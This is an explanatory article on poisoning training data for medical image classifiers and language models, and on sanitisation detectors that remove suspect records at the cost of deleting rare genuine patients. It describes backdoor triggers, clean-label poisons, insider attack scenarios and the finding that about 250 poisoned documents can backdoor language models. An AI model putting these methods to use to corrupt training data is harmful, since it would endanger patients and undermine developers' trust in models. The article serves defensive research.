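# Removing poisoned records from training data, and the cost of false positives in clinical datasets

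## Poisoned training data and the practice of deleting suspect records

Data poisoning means inserting or altering examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. One defence is data sanitisation, in which the developer scores the training examples for signs of tampering, removes those that look suspect, and trains the final model on the rest. The method is appealing in medicine, where training data pass through many hands and a tampered model could harm patients. But clinical datasets also contain many odd-looking records that nobody has tampered with, and a detector may flag those too.

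Suppose a group of hospitals pools a million chest X-rays to train a classifier to detect pneumonia. Each record consists of an image and a label, "pneumonia" or "no finding", assigned by a radiologist or a labelling program. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The classifier therefore learns patterns in the records, including any that somebody planted. A poisoned record, or poison, is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to change what the trained model does. A genuine record is one that nobody has tampered with. Genuine records can still look unusual, for example because the patient has a very rare lung disease or because an ageing machine leaves a streak across the film. The poison rate is the share of poisoned records in the training set, and the hospitals would normally not know it.

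### Kinds of poison

The crudest method changes the labels and leaves the images alone. Someone with access to the label file marks pneumonia cases as "no finding", and the classifier learns to miss the disease. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried a selective version on 26,684 chest X-rays. They picked one group of patients at a time, by age, sex or both, and flipped between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia labels. The classifier then missed more pneumonia in the chosen group, while its overall performance held up. Among the age groups they analysed, patients under 20 were the easiest to target and those between 40 and 60 the hardest. Much of the bias carried over to X-rays from two other collections, though this could not be tested for patients under 20 because those collections had none.

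Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack "undetectable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Overall test scores did not reveal the flips, but they ran no detectors over the flipped records. They do give a good reason to expect detection to be difficult. Chest X-ray labels already contain many accidental errors, from disagreement between doctors and from labelling software, and a malicious flip looks much like one of those.

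A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned records, that makes a model err when a chosen trigger appears in the input. To plant one in an X-ray classifier, an attacker stamps a small mark on some of the training images and labels every marked image with the diagnosis the mark is meant to produce. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) did this in *Explainability Matters* with a public collection of 112,120 real chest X-rays, using black squares of 1 to 16 pixels. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test cases on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. It peaked during training at 99.7% or higher for every size of square, compared with 27% in a control on clean data. The backdoored network did about as well as an untampered one on unmarked images, so a hospital's ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. One large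 limitation is that Nwadike and colleagues put the trigger on 40% of the training images, far more than any single technician could manage. The experiment therefore shows that a chest X-ray network can learn a backdoor, but we still don't know how few poisoned images that would take.

A radiologist who rechecked marked images with false labels would notice the mismatch. A clean-label poison avoids this because its label is correct. In the X-ray case, the attacker would add a faint pattern to images of healthy lungs and leave the label "no finding" in place. The classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of health, so when someone later adds it to a scan that shows pneumonia, the classifier passes the scan as clear. This is harder than using false labels because the pattern has to compete with the real signs of healthy lungs during training, and many earlier attacks used machine learning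 to optimise the pattern for this purpose. *Checkerboard* (2026), a general design rather than a medical one, generates its trigger from a fixed formula instead, and the attacker needs neither the training data nor access to the victim's model.

Some clean-label poisons need no trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes attacks that target a single test image. The attacker alters a training image very slightly, until the network's representation of it (the list of numbers the network computes internally for an input) nearly matches that of the target. The trained model then tends to give the target the poisoned image's label. In the pooled X-rays, such an attack would cause the model to misread one chosen scan and read the others normally.

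An attacker may also want to reduce a model's overall accuracy. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added 3% of poisoned examples to the training data of a spam filter and raised its error rate from 3% to 24% despite sanitisation. The same share of poison raised the error rate of a sanitised film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Both attacks targeted linear text classifiers, so the result may not carry over to the deep networks that read X-rays. Cinà and colleagues consider it unclear whether attacks of this kind can seriously damage deep networks in practice, because the known ones require control over a large part of the training set. A general loss of accuracy is also the one form of damage that a hospital's routine testing should catch, so poisoning that leaves overall accuracy intact is a greater worry for clinical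 models.

### How few poisons are enough

A few hundred poisoned records may be enough to corrupt a model even when they are mixed with a million genuine ones. The best evidence comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

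Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor at every model size they tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, a gauge of how unpredictable a text is, rose after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack and saw rises above 200.

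In a second set of experiments, they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and tried to make a model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model, where a given number of poisoned examples worked about equally well among 1,000 clean examples and among 100,000. One plausible reason is that genuine documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them seldom contradicts the planted rule. Larger models also learn more from each example.

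Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours, all in text, and did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Applying the findings on text to medical images is therefore an extrapolation, which Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They describe a hypothetical radiology system that begins to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider slipped about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million (0.025%) during routine data contributions. The errors resemble familiar health disparities, and years pass before anyone finds the source. Citing earlier work on backdoors in image networks, Abtahi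 and colleagues claim that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to compromise an image classifier, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million.

Experiments on real chest X-rays have used much higher rates. Nwadike and colleagues poisoned 40% of their images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Even 1% of a million images would be 10,000. Given what happened with text, it is sensible to plan for 250 poisoned images in a million, but neither experiment tested a rate close to that low.

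### Where bad records could enter

Poisoning happens outside medicine. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example because it was meant to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements from them. For health care, Abtahi and colleagues describe eight scenarios, which they say are projections and "not documented incidents". They did not attack any hospital system. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for the other three.

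In the simplest scenario, which is close to the pooled X-ray classifier, an employee with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 crafted images, and the classifier learns from them when its developers next retrain it. In two others, an insider falsifies the ratings that tune a clinical language model, or the feedback that teaches a scheduling program how to fill operating rooms. An insider at a transplant network could alter the records of 500 to 1,000 past allocation decisions among more than 100,000, and someone with access to records of past emergencies could alter them to poison a system that rations ventilators.

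The remaining scenarios would be harder to defend against, because the poisoned data is inaccessible to the defender or looks legitimate. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records; each trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model updates. One compromised hospital among 20 to 50 could send poisoned updates, and the others could not inspect its records. A vendor's pretrained model could already contain a backdoor, and the buyer would never see the training data that created it.

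In one poisoning scenario described by Abtahi and colleagues, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which automatic note-taking software writes into the record. The notes would be accurate transcripts of real appointments. A pattern would show only when many patients' records were compared, which privacy law makes difficult. Abtahi and colleagues rate the scenario as low-confidence and say that it has no precedent.

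Data sanitisation, then, suits the cases in which the developer holds the training records and can examine them.

### The sanitisation pipeline

Most developers cannot check a million X-rays by hand, and text is no easier to check. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes full expert screening of a language model's training data as impractical and prohibitively expensive, even though small amounts of false medical text can do harm. In sanitisation, a program called the detector checks the records first. Koh and colleagues set out the usual procedure, which for the X-ray classifier would go as follows.

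1. The developer fits the detector to the whole training set and gives each record a score for how suspicious it looks. A very simple score is the distance between a record and the average of all records with the same label: s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖, where x stands for the image as a list of numbers, y for its label and μ_y for that average.
2. The developer chooses a threshold τ_y for each label. One common rule sets it so that a fixed share of each class, such as the most extreme 5%, lies above it.
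3. The developer deletes every record whose score reaches the threshold.
4. The developer trains the classifier afresh on the records that remain.

This approach assumes that poisoned records should look different, because a record just like the genuine ones would hardly change the model. Whether the difference shows depends on the score. The detector also learns what is normal from data that already include the poisons, which can shift the average towards them. A rule that discards the most extreme 5% will remove 50,000 X-rays from a set of a million, whether the set contains 250 poisons or none.

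The term "data sanitization" comes from computer security. Koh and colleagues credit it to a 2008 paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, *Casting out Demons*, about sensors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to accept that attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues cut the traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small model on each. Every model then voted on whether each packet was abnormal, on the assumption that a given attack would appear in only a few slices. They removed the packets whose share of "abnormal" votes exceeded a threshold and trained the final sensor on the rest.

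The same group had already used the phrase in the title of a workshop paper the year before. *Data Sanitization*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, warns that false alarms may increase because "rare but legitimate events will be removed" from the training set, which is the difficulty that matters most for clinical data. Without sanitisation, neither of the two sensors tested caught any of the worm packets in the test traffic. After sanitisation, one caught all of them, and its false alarms rose only from 0.07% to 0.10% of packets. The other caught 77%, and its false alarms rose from 0.84% to 6.64%.

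The loss of rare traffic was partly intentional for Cretu and colleagues, who wanted to remove irregular packets along with attacks. They considered data such as the random part of a web cookie useless to a sensor. They could also send anything the finished sensor flagged to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server for a second check. But an unusual chest X-ray may be one of the few examples of a disease from which the classifier could learn.

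In this procedure, deleting a record removes it only from the training set. The hospital keeps the X-ray in its archive, the patient's chart does not change, and the doctors continue to use the same report. Deletion can affect patients only later and indirectly, by changing what the retrained classifier learns.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

The table shows a detector's four possible outcomes, two correct and two incorrect, for an invented set of 1,000 records, 100 of which are poisoned.

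| | Detector flags the record | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned record** | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Genuine record** | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

Recall is the share of poisoned records that the detector flags, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine records that it flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned. The detector flagged 135 records, 90 of them poisoned, so its precision is 67%.

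People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. In this example, one in three deletions is a mistake, not one in twenty, even though the false-positive rate is 5%. That rate is the share of genuine records that are wrongly flagged, so it would stay at 5% if the set contained no poisons at all, while precision would fall to zero. Precision depends on the poison rate as well as on the detector, and the invented set has a poison rate of 10%, four hundred times that of the hypothetical case of 250 images in a million.

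A hospital cannot calculate any of these figures for its own training data without already knowing which records are poisoned. Researchers obtain the figures by planting poisoned records in a dataset they assume is clean and counting how many the detector finds.

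## Detectors that look for outliers in the data

The oldest detectors flag records as suspect if they lie unusually far from the others or if a simple model fits them unusually badly. Researchers tested these detectors mainly on spam, film reviews and small image benchmarks, and by 2020 had published attacks that evaded them. Many later detectors adapt the same measures, whose faults are easiest to understand in the simple versions.

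### Five scores

Koh and colleagues compared five filters that all follow the four-step procedure described earlier and differ only in the score. The symbols x, y and μ_y mean the same as before.

**Sphere.** This detector uses the simple score given earlier, a record's distance from the class centre μ_y, and keeps the records inside a sphere around that centre. It weights every measurement equally, including those unrelated to the diagnosis.

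The **slab** filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres: s = |(μ₁ − μ₀) · (x − μ_y)|. For the pneumonia classifier, this line runs from the average clear X-ray to the average pneumonia X-ray. A streak across the film adds little to the score unless it resembles pneumonia. The records the filter keeps lie between two parallel planes, which gives it its name.

**Loss.** The developer trains a model on the whole dataset, including the poisoned records, then scores each record by its loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. An X-ray labelled "pneumonia" that the model reads as clear has a high loss.

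The **nearest-neighbour filter** scores each record by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and Koh and colleagues set k to 5. A cluster of patients far from the class centre can pass this filter if it has enough members, whereas the sphere filter would delete all of them.

**Singular values.** Measurements tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most of the variation in a dataset. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, finds these directions. The filter projects each record x onto them and scores it by the size of the remainder, s = ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where the columns of V are the directions. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared size.

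### An example with two laboratory values

In an invented example, a hospital trains a model to recognise infection from two blood tests: C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, and white-cell count. The developers rescale both tests so that patients without an infection average 0 on each, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. Infected patients have the same spread but average 2.4 on the first test and 1.8 on the second, which puts the centres of the two groups 3 units apart. The training set contains 1,000 patients from each group.

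Two further records are labelled "no infection". One, with values of 0 and 10, belongs to a real patient with chronic leukaemia, which can push the white-cell count very high without infection. The other is a poisoned record with values of 1.28 and 0.96, slightly closer to the infected average than to the uninfected one. One such record would change little, but an attacker who inserted many would teach the model to label mild infections as "no infection".

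| Filter | Leukaemia patient's score | Poison's score | Cut-off exceeded by 5% of ordinary uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10.0 | 1.6 | 2.45 |
| Slab | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Loss | 13.5 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | about 7.5 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Singular values | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1.96 |

(For the table, the slab score is divided by the distance between the centres, the loss comes from the best linear classifier for the two groups, the neighbours all share the record's label, and the singular-value filter keeps one main direction.)

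All five filters delete the leukaemia patient and keep the poison. The example favours the attacker, who chose values that an ordinary borderline patient might have. All five would catch a cruder poison with extreme values. But a stricter cut-off would not solve the problem. Lowering the sphere's cut-off to 1.6 would catch the poison but also delete 28% of the ordinary uninfected patients.

These scores measure how unusual a record is, which is only loosely related to whether it is harmful. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that because outlier detectors do not start from a particular wrong prediction, they "can select benign outliers".

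### Reject on negative impact

A more direct approach is to test whether a record makes the model worse. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, under the name "reject on negative impact", to defend SpamBayes, a spam filter that an organisation might retrain every week on its users' mail. The attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. These messages are correctly labelled as spam in the training set, so SpamBayes learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 of them in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes blocked so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from the filter.

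To judge a message, the defender trains one small filter with it and another without it, then compares their performance on test messages. If adding the message lowers performance enough, the defender leaves it out of the real training set. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of only 20 messages and test sets of 50. Small training sets make sense because a single message would hardly affect a filter trained on 10,000. The method significantly reduced the harm from the dictionary attack.

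In principle, this method should remove fewer unusual patients, because a strange but harmless record should pass, but the outcome depends on the test cases. In a training set of 20, the leukaemia patient's record would push the model towards treating a high white-cell count as harmless. If the test set contained several infected patients and nobody with leukaemia, the model would score worse with that record included, and the defender would reject it even though it was correct.

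The method also needs many test cases that the defender knows to be clean, according to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). Its success depends on the threshold for "enough damage", which defenders often set from the average negative impact of the training records. It also takes a lot of computation, since every record requires new models.

A more basic weakness is that a backdoor poison need not lower the test score at all, since the backdoor shows only when the trigger is present. Poisons aimed at one chosen scan need not lower it either. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a variant that measures a record's effect on the target case alone. But as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out, this variant works only if the defender already knows which case the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A hospital would rarely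 know this.

### A limit on the damage, and what it assumes

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot show that it would stop an unknown one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size could do. In the paper, the defender applies both the sphere and slab filters, then trains a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on the remaining records.

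The argument runs as follows. Let the training set contain n genuine records and εn poisons.

1. With enough data and a suitably restrained model, the loss on new cases is close to the average loss on the genuine training records.
2. Loss is never negative, so adding in the loss on the poisons can only raise the total. The total is therefore an upper limit on the part that matters.
3. Poisons outside the region F that the filter accepts have no effect, because the defender deletes them.

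It follows that for any choice of model parameters θ, the worst attack can cause a loss of no more than about

U(θ) = (average loss on the genuine records) + ε × (largest loss that any record inside F could have).

The certificate is the smallest value of U(θ) that the calculation can find. It covers any attack that adds εn records. But it bounds only the average loss, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor that leaves average performance intact.

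A stricter filter shrinks F and so reduces the second term of the formula. The formula leaves out the harm of deleting genuine records, because Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the defender trains on all of them, even those the filter would remove. They consider this a fair approximation as long as the filter does not remove important genuine data, but the certificate includes no test of that condition. Their example thresholds remove 30% of the data, which in the pooled chest X-rays would be 300,000 records. Losing 30% of a set of handwritten sevens may do little harm, since the images are so similar. It is much more doubtful that a clinical dataset can lose its most unusual 30% without harm.

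Their first experiments also used an "oracle" defender, who knows the true centre of each class. No real defender has this knowledge, but an attack that can beat the oracle can probably beat a real filter. The oracle did well on two image benchmarks, one of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens and the other of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker added poisons equal to 30% of the genuine data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%.

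On film reviews, by contrast, poisons amounting to 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 distinct words in the reviews, many of which have no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. The filter has to allow for ordinary variation in all of them, which gives the attacker many ways to make poisons that pass it. X-rays may resemble the reviews in this respect, because a full-size chest X-ray has far more pixels than the 784 of a handwritten digit, and most of them are unrelated to pneumonia. This is a guess, as the experiments included no medical images.

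A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that include the poisons. With 30% poison, this let the attacker move the estimated centres and tilt the line between them until the slab accepted records it should have excluded. The error rose to 40% on the handwritten digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. At 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets. In the hypothetical case of 250 poisons in a million records, the centres would hardly move, but poisons well inside the accepted region would still be a serious problem.

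The calculation requires clean data, which a developer who suspects poisoning does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a model in use.

### Poisons that support one another

Koh and colleagues then tested each of the five filters against attacks designed to get past all of them. The earlier attacks they tried all failed, so the filters offer some protection against an attacker who has not planned for them. The new attacks succeeded even though each filter deleted 5% of every class, which was more records than the attacker had added. As described earlier, these attacks raised the spam filter's error eightfold and more than doubled the film review classifier's. One of them raised the error on the dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but the error on the handwritten digits barely changed.

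The attacks worked partly because the poisoned records resembled one another. A group of similar odd records changes the standard the filter measures them against. Under the nearest-neighbour score, each member of the group has the other members as close neighbours. The loss filter relies on a model trained on all the data, and that model can reduce its total loss considerably by fitting the whole group, which leaves no member with a high loss. A large enough group can also become one of the main directions in the singular value decomposition, so its members have small remainders.

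The sphere and slab filters hold up better against this, because a small group cannot move an average very far. But they accept any record within the limit, and an attacker can stay within it. In the email experiments, Koh and colleagues found the sphere filter essential, because without it a poisoned record could lie arbitrarily far away and do unlimited damage. The slab and loss filters each reduced the final error by a few percentage points. Removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters would not have made the attacks any more effective.

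Koh and colleagues note that outlier tests suit anomalies that arise independently, such as a sensor fault or a typing error. The record of a patient with a very rare disease is also an independent anomaly, often with no similar record in the dataset. The nearest-neighbour filter would delete that patient's record and keep a coordinated group of poisoned records.

Koh and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker who knew the genuine training data, the test cases and the defender's training method. When the defender switched training methods without the attacker's knowledge, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters did not. The experiments still show that poisoned records can do a lot of damage without a filter flagging them as unusual.

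The attacks could have been stronger. Koh and colleagues mention in a footnote that an attacker might place poisoned records so that the filter removes especially valuable genuine ones, but they did not try this. Such an attack would do harm through the filter's false positives, and a hospital that deleted every flagged record without review would be vulnerable to it.

Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detection would solve the problem. For many kinds of data, they argue, an attacker could shift the dataset's averages with records that are each plausible, even if the defender had a perfect description of the genuine records. The poisoned records in the blood-test example are plausible in this way, because patients with those values exist and some of them have no infection. The records do damage because they are repeated, and a score for a single record does not measure repetition.

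### Trimming by loss

Repeating the loss filter can strengthen it. The ordinary version scores records with a model that the poisoned records have already influenced, so the model's mistakes affect which records are deleted. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) proposes such a method, called TRIM, for regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a category. The paper is also one of the few studies in this area to use real patient records. One of its three datasets covers 5,700 patients and is used to predict each patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from demographic details, genetic variants and other medication.

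TRIM starts from a training set of n genuine records and p poisons and works as follows.

1. Choose n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the model's error on every record in the full set.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and refit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing, which took a few dozen rounds at most in the experiments.

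A record removed in one round can return in the next, so an early mistake can be corrected. Some poisoned records may remain at the end, but only those that fit the final model fairly well and so distort it little. This approach addresses a problem with older statistical methods for handling outliers, which can miss poisoned records drawn from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the genuine data.

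TRIM has a guarantee for ordinary linear regression that depends on α, the number of poisons divided by the number of genuine records. On at least a fraction 1 − α of the genuine records, the best solution to the trimming problem has an average squared error no more than 1/(1 − α) times the error of a model trained on clean data. When α is 20%, that factor is 1.25. The algorithm may not find the best solution, but in most of the experiments the measured factor was below 1.01.

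TRIM requires an estimate of the number of poisoned records, which the hospital does not know. Its guarantee also leaves out a share α of the genuine records, or one patient in five when α is 20%. The theorem does not identify these patients, but TRIM would tend to drop someone who needs an unusual dose of warfarin for reasons the dataset does not record, because the model's dose prediction for that patient would have a large error.

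Records that a model fits poorly can still be useful to it. In *Less is More*, a study of a different kind of attack, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) trained a network on 40,556 unpoisoned photographs of house-number digits, deleted the images on which it had low confidence in the correct answer, and trained again. Deleting 6% of the images lowered accuracy on new ones from 94.3% to 92.7%, and deleting 30% lowered it to 89.4%. They did not compare this with deleting the same number of images at random, so part of the loss may come from having less data.

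### Deep networks

Most of this work used linear models. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested an outlier filter on a deep network with clean-label poisons. This is closer to the case of an X-ray classifier, although the images were everyday photographs. Their attack alters a few training images almost invisibly so that the trained network misreads one chosen picture. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images was enough to make a newly trained network misread the chosen picture 80% of the time.

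For the filtering test, Geiping and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 2,000 images (4% of the dataset), all in one class of 5,000. When the filter deleted the most outlying 10% of that class, it removed 248 poisons and 252 genuine images on average. Deleting 500 images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. When the filter deleted 20%, it removed 467 poisons and 533 genuine images, and left more than 1,500 poisons in the training set. Random deletion would have removed about 400 poisons.

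Geiping and colleagues found that the poisoned images lay about as far from the centre of their class as the genuine ones did, even in the network's own representation. The poisoned images differed in their effect on training, since each one nudged the network towards the wrong answer for the chosen picture. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* offers a general reason why measuring distance can fail to reveal this: two examples with similar representations can push a model's parameters in quite different directions.

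The test shows that applying the old distance score to a network's representations is not enough by itself. It covers only one attack on one benchmark, at a much higher poison rate than a hospital would expect, so it does not rule out filtering in general.

Cinà and colleagues describe several later detectors that search a trained network's representations for outliers or separate the records into clusters, and others that reconstruct a backdoor's trigger and remove the images that contain it. Some of these, including the spectral signatures method, look for a pattern shared by many poisons. They can therefore detect a group of poisons that passes a nearest-neighbour filter because its members resemble one another.

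## Detectors that look inside a trained model

A backdoor needs many poisons that share a trigger, and a network trained on them has to learn that trigger. Some detectors therefore train a network on the suspect dataset, poisons included, and search its representations of the training records for a group that differs from the rest. The developer discards this first network afterwards. The best-known of these detectors are spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, and SPECTRE, from 2021. Most of the evidence for them comes from small photographs and handwritten digits, although one recent test used shrunken chest X-rays.

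### Why poisons may stand apart

Suppose an attacker adds a small square, the trigger, to an X-ray that shows pneumonia and labels it "no finding". The network has learned from thousands of other records that the shadows in such an X-ray mean pneumonia. To output "no finding", it has to give the square enough weight to override the shadows. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training therefore amplifies the trigger. The square covers only a few pixels, but it becomes a large part of the network's internal representation of the image. X-rays correctly labelled "no finding" have no square, so the network represents them differently.

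*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives a related reason. The network labels a genuine record "no finding" because it detects healthy lungs, but it gives a poison the same label because it detects signs of pneumonia together with the trigger. It must still tell ordinary pneumonia from healthy lungs, so it keeps their features apart, and the poisons should lie near the pneumonia cases. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in handwritten digits, where the poisons lay close to genuine images of the digit they came from.

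Another possibility is that the network learns the backdoor as a separate shortcut, based on the trigger alone. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that nothing in training would then push the network to represent poisoned and genuine records alike. They call the belief that the two will separate the "latent separability assumption".

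None of these arguments proves that poisoned records must separate from clean ones. They are also weaker for clean-label poisons, since a healthy X-ray correctly labelled "no finding" contains no signs of disease for the trigger to override. But a detector has to make some assumption about the data or the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without one, finding backdoored examples is an ill-defined task.

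### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method works as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset and choose one of its later layers to supply the representation R(x) of each record x.
2. For each label, average the representations of all its records and subtract that average, R̄, from each of them.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. In linear algebra this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
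4. Give each record the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², the square of its position along v.
5. Delete the highest-scoring records from every class, one and a half times as many per class as the largest number of poisons expected, and retrain from scratch.

The singular-value filter described earlier ignores a record's position along the main directions. Spectral signatures score records by that position, so they would give high scores to a large group of similar poisoned records that the older filter misses.

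The reason v should point towards the poisons lies in the covariance, the table of numbers that describes how the representations vary together. Let ε be the poisoned share of one class, Δ the vector between the centre of the genuine records and the centre of the poisons, and Σ_D and Σ_W the covariances of the two groups. The covariance of the mixed class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

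The last term is extra variation along the line between the two centres. If it is large enough, v lies close to that line, and the poisons are far from the average. Tran and colleagues prove that if ε is below one half and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, some cut-off puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction.

When 10% of a class is poisoned, the centres must be about 7.7σ apart for the guarantee to hold. In the pooled X-rays, 250 poisoned records in a class of 500,000 would make ε 0.05%, and the required distance would be about 110σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed at smaller distances. Still, the formula shows why poison is harder to find when it makes up a small share of the class, even if there are enough poisoned records to plant a backdoor.

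Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. They put a coloured pixel, an X or an L on images from one class and added 250 or 500 of them to the 5,000 images in another class. In the main experiments, undefended networks misclassified 74% to nearly 100% of marked test images as the attacker intended. After deletion and retraining, this rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Most runs left ten or fewer poisoned images in the training set, and the worst left 57 out of 250.

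The representations were essential, because the same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisons. In one example, adding poisoned images to the cat class created a new main direction in the representations, raising the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

A mixed class might confuse the detector, since genuine differences within the class could also produce a strong direction. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets". The method still left at most six poisoned images in each of 16 runs. This is somewhat encouraging for a label such as "no finding", which covers people of all ages and builds. But cats and dogs each contributed thousands of images, so the experiment did not test how the method treats a group as small as a dozen patients with an unusual anatomy.

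*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provided a counterexample to Tran and colleagues' claim, made a year earlier, that spectral signatures are a property of "all known backdoor attacks". Its poisons show no visible trigger in the training set, and detection by spectral signatures hardly separated them from genuine images. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the 100 poisons, even though the test specified which class to search and let the method flag 135 images. At best, it found almost half.

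### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for two groups in the activations (the numbers in a representation) instead of one strong direction. Chen and colleagues' procedure has five steps.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training record.
3. Sort the records by label, and compress each class's activations to about ten numbers per record with independent component analysis, a standard statistical method.
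4. Split each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every record to the nearer one, moving the centres until the groups stop changing.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even if the class contains no poison. The quickest test compares the two groups' sizes. If the developer believes at most a certain share of any class is poisoned, a group smaller than that share is suspect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, most clean classes split fairly evenly, but two of the ten split 70 to 30.

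Another quick test uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct two groups are. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored 0.13 or more, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no single threshold separated all the poisoned classes from the clean ones.

The most reliable test, which Chen and colleagues call exclusionary reclassification, takes longer. The developer removes the suspect group, trains a new network without it and uses that network to label the removed records. The new network should label genuine records correctly and assign poisoned ones to the class they came from, since it has not learned the trigger. The score is the number of records given their existing label, divided by the number given the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison. In the experiments, poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less and clean groups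 3.5 or more. In clinical data, a network trained without any examples of an unusual condition might mislabel those patients too, making a genuine group look poisoned.

With 10% poison in handwritten digits, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on road signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature. It also worked on mixed classes, such as one that combined sevens, eights and nines. Chen and colleagues suggest that natural subgroups separate less clearly than poisons because a network doesn't need to learn differences between records that share a label.

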